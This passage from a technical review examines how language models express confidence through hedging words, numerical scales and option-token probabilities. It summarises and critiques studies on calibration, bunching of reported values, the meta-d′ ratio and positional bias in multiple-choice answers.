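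A model that ignored its input and always returned 50 would have an expected error of 25 for random starting numbers. A model that can return only $k$ different numbers has an expected error of at least $25/k$, which it reaches if the numbers are evenly spaced and it always picks the nearest one. GPT-5.5 returned 15 different numbers, so its minimum expected error was 1.7, and its actual error was 4.5. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 all had errors below 7.

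Qwen-14B, GPT-5.4 nano, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B had errors between 26 and 28, which is worse than always answering 50. Mistral's final numbers had no statistically detectable relation to its starting numbers. Size seems to matter, since Gemma 4's error was 7.6 with 26 billion parameters and 20.7 with 8 billion. Asking a small model what its own hedges mean is therefore unreliable.

The study didn't include questions with answers, so it can't show whether a model's hedges match the numbers it would state for the same answers. A model could interpret "likely" as 70% and still use it for answers that are right 40% of the time.

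### How models use the words

Liu, Zong and colleagues measured how often models are right when they use each hedging word. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven datasets covering general knowledge, arithmetic, medicine and law.

The researchers prompted the model to include one hedging word in each answer. For each word, they calculated the share of answers containing it that were correct on a set of training questions, and used that share as the confidence of test answers with the same word. As a baseline, they asked the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 on the same test questions.

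| Source of confidence | Average ECE, seven models | ECE, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Words, with values from the same dataset | 8.17% | 8.55% |
| Words, with values from another dataset | 17.73% | 11.84% |
| Stated numbers | 16.60% | 7.56% |

Hedging words look about twice as well calibrated as numbers when the words are assigned values from the same dataset, but this comparison favours the words. The researchers based each word's value on the model's actual accuracy, but took the numbers at face value. For a fair comparison, they would also have to replace each stated number with the model's accuracy on the training answers where it gave that number. A model that says "95%" when it is right 70% of the time would then lose most of its calibration error too.

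A low calibration error also doesn't show that the words are informative, since assigning every word the dataset's overall accuracy would bring the error close to zero. The actual values were fairly close to uniform. Within a dataset, their standard deviation was about 20% of their mean, and 12% for words used at least 100 times. Some of the spread among rarer words is probably noise, since an accuracy based on ten answers has a margin of error of about 23 points.

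The error roughly doubles across datasets because a word's accuracy depends on how hard the questions are. The correlation between a word's accuracy on a dataset and the model's overall accuracy there averaged 0.76. If models fully adjusted their language to difficulty, they would use weaker words on hard questions, and "likely" would keep roughly the same value across datasets. Liu and Cohan found the same weakness when they used GPT-5's word values to predict its self-consistency on new answers. The average error was 0.11 within a dataset and 0.26 across datasets.

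Liu, Zong and colleagues used separate prompts for the two formats, so a model could give different answers to the same question. They also report only averages, which don't show whether models used "fairly certain" and "80%" for the same questions. Liu and Cohan did not ask for a number.

### Why two studies disagree about word order

The two studies seem to disagree about whether hedging words stay in the same order when their values shift, with "probably" always above "possibly". Liu, Zong and colleagues found an average rank correlation between datasets of only 0.21. In Liu and Cohan's study of 13 models and 11 datasets, 11 of the models had a correlation of 0.68 or more.

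Much of the difference probably comes from answers without a hedge. Both studies count "no hedge" as another hedging word, but Liu, Zong and colleagues told models to include a hedging word in every answer, which should make unhedged answers rare. Liu and Cohan asked for at most one per sentence, so models could use none. When Liu and Cohan excluded unhedged answers, the correlation fell for 11 of the 13 models.

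| Model | With "no hedge" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.68 | 0.80 |

A short calculation shows how one item can have such a large effect. Suppose a model uses $n$ hedging words, and their order on one dataset is unrelated to their order on another. The expected correlation is zero, and the squared rank differences add up to $n(n^2-1)/6$ on average. If "no hedge" then comes first on both datasets, it adds nothing to this sum but raises the number of items to $n+1$, so the expected correlation becomes

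$$\rho = 1 - \frac{n(n^2-1)}{(n+1)\left((n+1)^2-1\right)} = 1 - \frac{n-1}{n+2} = \frac{3}{n+2}.$$

With five words this is 0.43, and with ten it is 0.25, even though the order of the words is random.

Even without "no hedge", the median correlation in Liu and Cohan's study is 0.39, higher than the 0.21 in Liu, Zong and colleagues' study. The method of averaging may explain part of the difference. Liu and Cohan used Fisher's transformation, which gives extra weight to correlations close to 1, while Liu, Zong and colleagues used the ordinary average. For example, the ordinary average of 0.20 and 0.99 is about 0.60, but the Fisher average is 0.89. The studies also used different models and datasets, and accuracy may give a less stable order than self-consistency.

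Noise from rare words is a less likely explanation. When Liu, Zong and colleagues kept only words with at least 100 uses, the average correlation was still 0.21.

### Fitting a value to each phrase

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared the numerical values people assign to hedging phrases with values fitted to each model. They combined psychological studies into a table of human values for 115 phrases, averaging 336 ratings each. "Likely" has a value of 0.655 and "very likely" 0.853. Because the studies used different scales and participants, close values in the table are not always comparable. For example, "absolutely certain" has a lower value (0.920) than "certain" (0.962).

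Their fitting method, VOCAL, gives each phrase $i$ an adjustable value $c_i$. If an answer $y$ contains several phrases, its confidence $c_y$ is the average of their values. With $z = 1$ for a right answer and $z = 0$ for a wrong one, VOCAL chooses the values that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-z\log c_y - (1-z)\log(1-c_y)\big] + \gamma\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}(c_i-c_j)^2.$$

The first term penalises high confidence in wrong answers and low confidence in right ones. If every answer contained only one phrase, this term alone would set each phrase's value to the accuracy of the answers containing it. That is Liu, Zong and colleagues' marker confidence, which VOCAL extends to answers with several phrases.

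The second term pulls similar phrases towards similar values, so that common phrases help set the values of rare ones. The default similarity $W_{ij}$ is the overlap in three-item sequences, and for single words the items must be letters. "Likely" and "unlikely" share four of their six distinct sequences, so the term also pulls these opposites together, although its weight $\gamma$ is only 0.005.

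The fitted values separated right answers from wrong ones better than the human table did. The largest gain was for GPT-4o on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, where the AUROC rose from 0.41 (worse than chance) to about 0.6. VOCAL also beat two measures based on the token probabilities of a single answer in five of six comparisons. For Qwen2.5-72B on SciQ, its AUROC was 0.717, against 0.568 and 0.555 for the token measures. But VOCAL was fitted on 300 graded questions per dataset, while the token measures used no grades. The answers also came from different prompts, and the study did not test stated percentages.

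The fitted values for GPT-4o on SciQ look very unlike human readings: 0.677 for "almost certain", 0.355 for "very likely" and 0.000 for "likely". These may be ranks or rescaled scores, because the 11 values in the comparison run exactly from 0 to 1 and are all multiples of 1/31 after rounding, which fitted probabilities would not normally be. The 0.000 may only mean that "likely" came last, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o's "likely" answers were always wrong.

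Values fitted to one model's answers on SciQ also worked fairly well for other models, with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.72. So models seem to share some habits in how they use hedging phrases, even where those habits differ from human usage.

### Volunteered hedges and supplied words

VOCAL's prompt and the five-label format of Ghosh and colleagues both give the model the words to use. A supplied list gives the tester a usable word for nearly every answer, but the model may choose words it would never use in an ordinary chat. When models choose their own wording, most answers contain no hedge, and the tester has to decide what an unhedged answer means, which varies between models. On SciQ, Liu and Cohan found a self-consistency of 0.99 for Qwen3-32B's unhedged sentences but 0.74 for GPT-5's, which was lower than the 0.81 for GPT-5's sentences with "most likely".

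*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) studied hedging in free answers with 16 models and 10 datasets. A judge model splits each response into claims and rates from 0 to 1 how decisively the response states each one. Faithfulness is one minus the average gap between decisiveness and self-consistency. For example, "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961" contains two claims. If their decisiveness is 0.95 and 0.40 and their self-consistency is 1.00 and 0.90, the gaps are 0.05 and 0.50, and faithfulness is 0.725.

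The models' faithfulness was poor without instructions to express uncertainty, and a general instruction to do so helped only slightly. Prompts that told models to reflect on their own confidence raised faithfulness by up to 61%. The judge's ratings only roughly approximate human readings, since its scores for short answers correlated at 0.665 with human ratings of the same hedges.

A model can also score higher on faithfulness without becoming more informative. The score for a whole dataset weights every level of self-consistency equally, so a model that is always fully decisive gets about 0.50, while one that always hedges at 0.50 gets about 0.75, even though neither varies its language with its confidence. Something similar may have happened when Liu and Cohan tried a prompt of this kind on four models. In all four, hedging words came to differ less in self-consistency, and for Llama-3.1-8B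 their relative spread fell from 0.29 to 0.13.

*MetaFaith* compares hedging words with self-consistency on the same responses, but not with stated numbers. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) asked each model the same questions in three ways: with no mention of confidence, with an instruction to hedge when uncertain, and with a request for a numerical confidence. They used a small model trained on human ratings to convert the hedges to numbers.

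| Model and dataset | ECE: volunteered hedges | ECE: requested hedges | ECE: numbers | AUROC: volunteered hedges | AUROC: requested hedges | AUROC: numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, SimpleQA | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 mini, NQ-Open | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 mini, PopQA | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| gpt-oss-120b, SimpleQA | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
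| gpt-oss-120b, NQ-Open | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| gpt-oss-120b, PopQA | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Asking for hedges improved both calibration and discrimination in every row, so models can express more doubt in words than they volunteer. Numbers separated right answers from wrong ones better than requested hedges in five rows and tied in the sixth. But requested hedges were better calibrated than numbers on NQ-Open and PopQA. This may be because people read many hedges as moderate confidence, which is close to the models' accuracy on those questions. GPT-5 mini answered nearly 60% of NQ-Open questions correctly but only about 20% of SimpleQA questions, and on SimpleQA its hedges were worse calibrated than its numbers.

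Converting hedging words to numbers adds some uncertainty. On test sentences, the small model's typical error was about 7 points out of 100, compared with 14 for GPT-5 with a direct prompt. However, Tao and colleagues kept only about a quarter of the 50,000 human ratings and removed those far from the average for each confidence level. Ordinary readers would disagree more, so the true error is probably larger.

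The three prompts also produced separate answers. Kumaran fixed the answer first, but had the model choose its confidence wording from a supplied scale. A direct test of free hedging would take an answer in which the model used "probably" without being asked to, remove the word, and ask the model in a new conversation for its confidence in the same claim as a percentage.

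## How much does the number scale itself shape the answer?

A model writes its confidence number as text, one token at a time, and the scale in the prompt affects which numbers it writes. This applies even to percentages, which seem to avoid the problems of hedging words because 90% means the same to everyone.

### How a model writes a percentage

A model writes "95" in one step or two, depending on how it divides numbers into tokens. Qwen models write a 9 and then a 5, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), while newer Llama models and the latest open GPT models have a single token for every number of up to three digits.

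With single tokens, a percentage comes from a distribution over 101 candidates. *ConfTuner* (2025) computes it from the raw scores $f_i$ that the model gives to the tokens 0 to 100:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(f_i)}{\sum_{j=0}^{100}\exp(f_j)}.$$

Suppose the model gives 95 a probability of 0.40, 90 a probability of 0.35 and 80 a probability of 0.25. Under greedy decoding it writes 95, although the average of the distribution is 89.5. On another question it might give 95 a probability of 0.90 and 90 a probability of 0.10, for an average of 94.5. It writes 95 again, so the written answers don't show the difference between the two distributions.

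Some percentages also appear much more often than others in training text. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) found spikes at 50%, 95% and 100% in the Pile, a large training dataset, and suggests that phrases like "95% confidence interval" contribute to the imbalance. But people don't always use high percentages to express confidence. In a sample of 100 forum posts containing "100%", 22 used it to express doubt, as in "I'm not 100% sure".

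Frequency alone can't explain which numbers models write. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed the probability that open-weight models give to each integer when asked for a random one. For numbers from 1 to 100, instruction-tuned models gave almost no probability to multiples of 10 or to either endpoint. Their base versions, before this tuning, gave the multiples of 10 from 10 to 90 about as much probability as a uniform choice would. Yet round numbers dominate confidence reports, so any pull towards them must depend on what the number is for.

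### Three values for most answers

*Rescaling Confidence* (Dai, 2026) is the most detailed study of confidence scales. It covers six main models and three datasets: 1,000 exam questions from MMLU, 1,319 arithmetic problems from GSM8K, and 817 questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. In response to each prompt, the models gave an answer and stated their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, almost always choosing from a handful of values.

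| Model | Commonest report | Share of top three values | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42.1%) | 85.3% | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68.4%) | 92.1% | 17 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 (35.6%) | 78.2% | 28 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 (38.9%) | 81.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51.2%) | 88.6% | 19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (55.8%) | 90.3% | 15 |

Confidence reports that bunch at a few values can still be informative. GPT-5.2's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.88, and the lowest AUROC, for Qwen3-30B, was 0.74. But the most common values were too high. GPT-5.2 was right about 85% of the time when it wrote 95, and Qwen3-30B was right about 71% of the time when it wrote 100.

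At least one of the study's figures for this bunching is wrong. On MMLU, GPT-5.2's most common value accounted for 40.8% of its reports, and its top three for 83.2%. Any distribution with those shares has an entropy (a measure of spread) of at least 1.9 bits, but Dai gives 1.48. The general finding doesn't depend on the entropy figure, and other studies also find strong bunching. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, got near-ceiling reports from small Qwen models.

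### Three ways to change the scale

Dai then varied the ends of the scale, $l$ and $u$, and kept the rest of the prompt the same. The lower end always meant "no confidence at all" and the upper end "absolute certainty". To compare scales, the study converts each report $c$ to a number between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{c-l}{u-l}.$$

An honest speaker with a credence of 0.90 would write 90 on a scale of 0 to 100, 18 on 0 to 20, 96 on 60 to 100, and 66 on 0 to 73.

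The first manipulation varied the number of levels by setting the top of the scale at 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, to test whether extra levels carry extra information or go unused. The second raised the bottom of the scale to 20, 40 or 60, to see whether models would spread their reports over the new range. The third used irregular ranges, such as 0–73, 14–86 and 3–38, to see whether models would still choose multiples of five when the endpoints were not round numbers.

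The main outcome measure was meta-d′, which comes from research on human confidence. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain it by starting from a task with two kinds of stimulus, such as a faint signal that is either present or absent. If $H$ is the share of signals the person detects and $F$ the share of empty trials on which they wrongly report one, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

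where $z$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $H = 0.84$ and $F = 0.16$, $d'$ is about 2. This measures the evidence available for the answer itself.

Meta-d′ measures the evidence that shows up in the confidence ratings. It is the value of $d'$ at which an ideal observer, who used all the evidence behind each answer when rating it, would give high confidence to the same share of right answers and the same share of wrong answers as in the data. The ratio meta-d′/$d'$ is called metacognitive efficiency. If $d'$ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.5, the ratio is 0.75, so a quarter of the evidence was lost between the answer and the rating.

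These are the efficiency ratios that Dai reports:

| Model | 0–5 | 0–20 | 0–100 | 60–100 | 0–73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

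Every model did best on the 0–20 scale and clearly worse on the 60–100 scale. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point between coarser and finer scales.

### Is the ratio really an efficiency?

The denominator is a problem because Dai describes $d'$ as the ability to distinguish correct from incorrect answers, which is what meta-d′ is supposed to measure. Dai defines only two rates, both based on confidence, and names no pair of stimuli from which to compute an ordinary $d'$. GSM8K has no such pair, because the model has to work out a number.

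The published figures support the same conclusion. Dividing each model's meta-d′ by its meta-d′/d′ ratio on the 0–100 scale gives a $d'$ between 1.92 and 2.01 for all six models, although their accuracy ranges from 68% to 81%. In an unbiased two-choice task, $d'$ equals $2z(\text{accuracy})$, or 0.94 at 68% and 1.76 at 81%. The three datasets are not two-choice tasks, so these values don't apply to them, but a real $d'$ should still differ between a weak model and a strong one.

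The ratio is therefore roughly meta-d′ divided by 2, and it does not correct for how hard the questions are for each model, so GPT-5.2's higher ratio doesn't show that it uses its evidence better than Qwen3-30B. Changing the scale may also affect meta-d′ itself. A tester can directly compute $z$ of the first confidence rate minus $z$ of the second. Fleming and Lau call this type 2 $d'$ and warn that it shifts with a person's overall tendency to report high confidence, which a change of scale could easily alter.

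Comparing scales within one model is safer, because a faulty denominator (d′) matters less if it stays the same. But LLaMA-4-Scout's implied d′ fell from 2.00 on the 0–100 scale to 1.87 on the 0–20 scale, while its accuracy barely changed. Its ratio therefore rose by 9%, from 0.76 to 0.83, although its meta-d′ rose by only 2%, from 1.52 to 1.55. GPT-5.2's meta-d′ rose by 0.08 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.14), so the advantage of 0–20 is probably real for that model but small. Oddly, GPT-5.2's ratio rose by exactly 0.03 at all three sampling temperatures and under all three prompt wordings.

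Calibration appears to improve more, mostly because of the binning. With ten bins of equal width, GPT-5.2's expected calibration error on MMLU fell from 0.082 on the 0–100 scale to 0.054 on the 0–20 scale. With bins that each hold the same number of answers, it fell only from 0.051 to 0.048. LLaMA-4-Maverick's error likewise fell by 0.033 with equal-width bins but only 0.003 with equal-count bins.

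### When the same number means less

The results on the 60–100 scale are harder to interpret, because a model that keeps writing the same numbers will appear less confident after conversion to a 0–1 scale. A report of 90 converts to 0.90 on a scale of 0 to 100, but to (90 − 60)/40 = 0.75 on a scale of 60 to 100.

The same habit can make discrimination seem to disappear. The study calculates its two rates by counting a report as high confidence if its converted value is above 0.9 (it also tests a cutoff of 0.95). Suppose a model writes 95 for the Panama Canal and 90 for the Corinth Canal on both scales. On 0–100 the values are 0.95 and 0.90, so only Panama counts as high. On 60–100 they are 0.875 and 0.75, so both count as low. The model still rates Panama higher, and AUROC would be unchanged, but a measure that uses only the high and low labels no longer shows any difference.

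This cut-off also disadvantages coarse scales. On a 0–10 scale, a 9 converts to exactly 0.9, so only a 10 counts as high. On a 0–5 scale, only a 5 does. The poor result for 0–5 may therefore be partly due to the cut-off rather than the small number of levels.

On the 60–100 scale, however, all six models packed their reports more tightly near the top instead of repeating their old numbers. This tighter packing loses information wherever the tester puts the cut-off. The central 90% of GPT-5.2's reports covered 12.4% of the 0–100 scale, or about 12 points. The same numbers would have covered 31% of the 60–100 scale, but its reports there covered only 7.2%, or about 3 points. One possible reason is that the models treat the scale as ordinary percentages, on which 60 is fairly high, even when the prompt says that 60 means no confidence at all. They would then rarely report numbers near the bottom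 of the scale.

The unusual ranges give clearer evidence that models favor multiples of five. Only about 20% of the whole numbers from 0 to 73 are multiples of five, but they made up 76.8% of GPT-5.2's reports on that scale, down from 94.2% on 0–100. On 3–38, the share was still between 58% and 68% for every model. Also on 3–38, 8.6% of GPT-5.2's reports and 21.2% of Qwen3-30B's fell outside the range by more than 5% of its width.

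Dai attributes the models' tendency to answer in multiples of five to how often number tokens occur in training text. As support, the study shows that in two open models, multiples of five held over 90% of the probability among the top five tokens on the 0–100 scale, and under 70% on the 0–20 scale. But under greedy decoding, a model that writes mostly multiples of five must give them high probability. The result therefore shows that the tendency is present in the model's output distribution, but doesn't show what caused it.

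A smaller scale is not always better. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) used problems in which Bayes' rule gives the correct probability, so the error of each report is known exactly. On smaller scales, models were much less likely to give a number that matched one in the prompt, but their answers were further from the correct probability. The drop in matches may not mean that models copied less, since a small scale can make the copied number harder to write. The models were estimating the probabilities of events, not their confidence in an answer, so the result doesn't contradict the advantage of the 0–20 scale, but it is a reason not to assume that the advantage extends to other tasks.

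### Eight values for 872 reviews

Bunching also limits how useful the scores are. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked Qwen3-32B to label 872 film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative and to give a confidence from 0 to 100. The model used only eight values: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98, and it gave 95 more than half the time.

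Suppose a company wants to keep only the labels the model is most confident in and have people check the rest. If people check the least confident 23.6%, the remaining labels are 97.9% accurate. To reach 98%, the company has to move to the next threshold, where people check 39.7% and the remaining labels are 98.7% accurate. No confidence value lies between the two thresholds, so people have to check another 16% of the data even though the company needed only 0.1 points more accuracy.

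Narrowing the scale to 0–9 did not help. The model used seven values on the same reviews, mostly 8 and 9, and average performance across four datasets was almost identical on the two scales. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers also bunched, and the bunching persisted when the models reasoned before answering.

Sparse scores can also distort comparisons between formats. Merdjanovska and colleagues measured performance by the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots the accuracy of the remaining answers as the tester rejects more of the least confident ones. By convention, the curve ends at an accuracy of 1 when no answers remain. If a model always reports 95% confidence and is right 70% of the time, no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones, so the area should be 0.70. If the tester joins the two ends of the curve with a straight line, the area becomes 0.85, which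 credits the model with ranking its answers even though it gave them all the same score.

The effect was large in real data. With straight lines, the best of five methods for Qwen3-32B was to sample four answers and use the share that agreed as the confidence, which scored 0.808. With steps, which hold the accuracy constant until the next real threshold, the same method scored 0.683 and came last. The probability of the label token, which takes a different value for almost every answer, scored 0.723 both ways.

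### Weighting the digits

The remedy that Merdjanovska and colleagues propose is to use the probabilities behind the digits as well as the digits themselves. For a two-digit report, they compute

$$C = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(\text{tens}=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{units}=d).$$

If the model writes 95 after giving the tens digit 9 a probability of 0.7 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the probability-weighted value of the tens is 87. If it then gives the units digit 5 a probability of 0.8 and 0 a probability of 0.2, the weighted value of the units is 4, and the confidence becomes 91. The result would be closer to 95 if the other digits had lower probabilities, so the method can distinguish between answers for which the model writes the same number.

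The formula is an approximation, because the units digit depends on the tens digit. In the example, the probabilities for 5 and 0 apply only after the model has written a 9. If the model always wrote 80 after starting with an 8, the exact average would be 0.7 × 94 + 0.3 × 80 = 89.8. A tester who queries a hosted model through a standard API can't see what would have followed the 8. The formula also doesn't account for 100, whose first digit is a 1. That matters little for Qwen3-32B on SST-2, where the highest reported confidence was 98, but it would matter for a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote 100 for most answers in Dai's study.

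On SST-2, weighting increased the number of distinct values from 8 to 630, and the company in the example would have to set aside only 28.1% of the labels to reach 98% accuracy. Across the four datasets, the area under the stepwise curve rose from 0.713 to 0.736, but the AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670 and calibration error was practically unchanged. So the hidden probabilities contain some information about which answers are right, but far less than the increase in distinct values suggests. Asking for the two most likely labels, each with a confidence, gave a higher AUROC (0.689) without any access to token probabilities.

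Averaging four sampled percentages scored 0.734, about as well as weighting on the stepwise curve, but used four times as many tokens. Averaging is still useful when a model's token probabilities are hidden. They were hidden for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and averaging raised its area from 0.771 to 0.790. Testers who can't see token probabilities can also ask the model to rank its answers instead of using a number scale.

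## Do multiple-choice and yes/no answers show the doubt a model states?

In a multiple-choice or yes/no format, the model picks a letter or says "true", and a tester who can see the token probabilities can read its confidence from them without asking the model to describe its doubt. These probabilities vary more finely than stated percentages, which cluster at a few values. But they are also distorted in other ways, and they often disagree with the confidence the same model states.

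### From raw scores to option probabilities

A tester computes option probabilities in the same way as the distribution over percentages, but uses only the raw scores, or logits, $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_K$ of the $K$ option letters:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(\ell_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(\ell_j)}.$$

In the earlier Suez Canal example, logits of 3.26 for 1859, 5.0 for 1869, 2.0 for 1875 and 1.3 for 1882 would give probabilities of 0.14, 0.80, 0.04 and 0.02.

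The formula ignores everything the model might write instead of a letter. Suppose the model is about to begin its reply with "The" and gives the four letters a total probability of only 0.05, of which B gets 0.04. The option probability of B is still 0.80. Chat models often open with words like "Certainly" or "Sure", and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites earlier evidence that these models' first-token probabilities match their accuracy poorly. When the first token and the written answer disagree, the written answer is less sensitive than the first token to the order of the options, according to work summarised in *Bits or permutations?* (2026).

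A simple precaution is to record the total probability of the answer tokens before rescaling. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) did this for Qwen3.8-27B. The median total was 0.968, so the answer tokens usually held nearly all the probability. But for questions asking whether one of two labels applied, 29.8% of the totals were below 0.8.

Option probabilities also depend on which alternatives are listed, because they exclude any credence in unlisted answers. If a model's credence is 30% for the right option and 1% for each of three implausible ones, the right option's probability is 0.30/0.33, or about 91%, although the model's honest stated confidence without options would be 30%.

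The effect of the number of options is harder to measure. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) points out that in the best-known comparison, the benchmark with more options also has harder questions. Accuracy is 16% to 33% lower on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, than on MMLU, which has four.

### Letters and order

A model may also favour a letter whatever option it holds. PriDe, a widely used correction method, treats the observed probability as the model's preference for an option's content multiplied by its preference for the letter, then rescaled. Suppose the model's preferences for the four years are 0.14, 0.80, 0.04 and 0.02, as before, and its preferences for the letters are 0.40 for A and 0.20 for each of the others. With 1869 at B, its probability is

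$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{0.14 \times 0.40 + (0.80 + 0.04 + 0.02) \times 0.20} = 0.70.$$

If 1869 and 1859 swap places, the probability of 1869 rises to 0.89. The model chooses the same year both times, so a test of the answers alone would miss the 19-point change in confidence.

When the model favors two answers almost equally, the same preference for the letter A changes which one it picks. If it gives one year 0.45 and another 0.40, and the second year is at A, multiplying by the letter weights of 0.2 and 0.4 gives 0.09 and 0.16, so the model picks the second year.

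Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, measured such changes in 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks. They asked each question once per rotation of its options, so that every option appeared once at every letter. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes. The positional skew is the standard deviation, across letters, of how often the model chooses each letter on those questions. If $f$ gives each letter's share of all answers and $g$ its share of the answers to questions that flip, then

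$$\mathrm{SD}(f) = \text{flip rate} \times \mathrm{SD}(g).$$

The identity holds because a stable answer falls on each letter exactly once, so it can't make the shares uneven. It also means that two models can have the same overall letter bias even if one flips often with a slight lean towards A and the other flips rarely but nearly always towards A.

Flips were closely related to doubt. Across combinations of model and benchmark, the flip rate had a rank correlation of −0.95 with accuracy. Within a benchmark, flips were concentrated on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities, and the gap between those probabilities separated flipping questions from stable ones with a median AUROC of 0.85. This was also true of questions that a model got wrong in every order, so the pattern isn't just due to flips being common on wrong answers. Giving the same answer after the options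 are reordered is therefore some evidence of confidence, though a model can also keep choosing the same wrong option.

Dividing out the letter preference reduces the skew but prevents almost no flips. Asking each question with the options in one order and then in reverse, and multiplying each option's two probabilities, stops about a third of the flipping questions from flipping, though the model settles on the wrong option for some of them. *Rigel-Ladon* reports that, on two tasks with 20 options, correcting for labels and averaging over all rotations reduced the flip rate from 0.33 to 0.18 or less, but required running the model once per rotation.

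The most accurate models show less evidence of order effects, partly because high accuracy limits how often their answers can flip. Every question that flips produces at least one wrong answer, so the flip rate can't exceed $K(1-A)$, where $K$ is the number of options and $A$ is the accuracy over all rotations. With four options and 95% accuracy, the limit is 20%. *Bits or permutations?* cites a test of four commercial models in which position bias was statistically detectable only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%.

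### Thirty models on eight tasks

In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared option probabilities with stated confidence in 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. The eight classification tasks ranged from judging grammar to answering exam questions. The models answered each question and stated their confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers used the probability of the chosen option as the model's token confidence.

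Within a task, the Pearson correlation across questions between stated confidence and option probability averaged only 0.135. When the model stated unusually high confidence on a question, its option probability was therefore only slightly more likely to be unusually high.

The researchers also averaged both measures over all the questions for each combination of model, task and prompt, and correlated the averages. The correlation was 0.26 for base models, which have had no instruction tuning, and −0.005 for instruction-tuned models. Pooling the two groups gave a higher correlation, 0.48, because instruction-tuned models tend to have higher values on both measures.

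For individual questions, the average correlation between option probabilities and stated confidence was slightly higher in instruction-tuned models (0.172) than in base models (0.118), with a p-value of 0.054. These results don't support the conclusion that instruction tuning destroys the link between the two measures. Calibration differed more clearly and was worse in instruction-tuned models, where stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.287, compared with 0.191 in base models.

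Part of the weak correlation comes from saturation, the same bunching near the maximum that weakens correlations between numbers and labels. A simple formula gives the size of the effect. Suppose two formats report the same credence, each with independent noise. If the credence has a standard deviation of $\sigma_c$ across questions and the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma_\varepsilon$ in both formats, the expected correlation is

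$$r = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}.$$

If each format has noise of 0.05 and the credences vary by 0.20, the correlation between the two formats is 0.94. If the credences vary by only 0.02 because almost all are near 1, the correlation falls to 0.14, even though the noise is the same.

Converting logits to probabilities makes saturation worse. With two options, a lead of 5 in the logits gives a probability of 0.993 and a lead of 10 gives 0.99995, a difference of less than 0.01. A rank correlation would still register this difference, unless the model's stated confidence is 10 in both cases.

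Zhang and colleagues found that small base models often stated a confidence of 8 or 10 for nearly everything, while large instruction-tuned models had option probabilities near 1. In a regression, more varied stated confidence was associated with a higher correlation between the two measures, but also with a larger distance between their values. Getting a model to use more of the scale may therefore help rank its answers without making the numbers accurate.

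Asking a model for its confidence could change that confidence, which would affect all such comparisons. Removing the request left accuracy the same and barely changed the option probabilities, and in instruction-tuned models none of the measures changed significantly. Stated confidence was easier to change, since praise, criticism and irrelevant remarks in the prompt all raised it.

### The words before the answer

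For a free-text answer, token confidence combines the probabilities of several tokens. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, used the geometric mean of these probabilities, which keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they are long. If a model writes "1869" as the tokens "18" and "69", with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the score is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.4} = 0.6$.

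Each of those probabilities depends on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang measured this effect in five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, for a total of 20 combinations. One prompt asked the model for a short guess and the probability that it was correct. They kept the guess, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and computed the guess's token score after different texts, including the prompt that had produced it and just the question followed by "Answer:".

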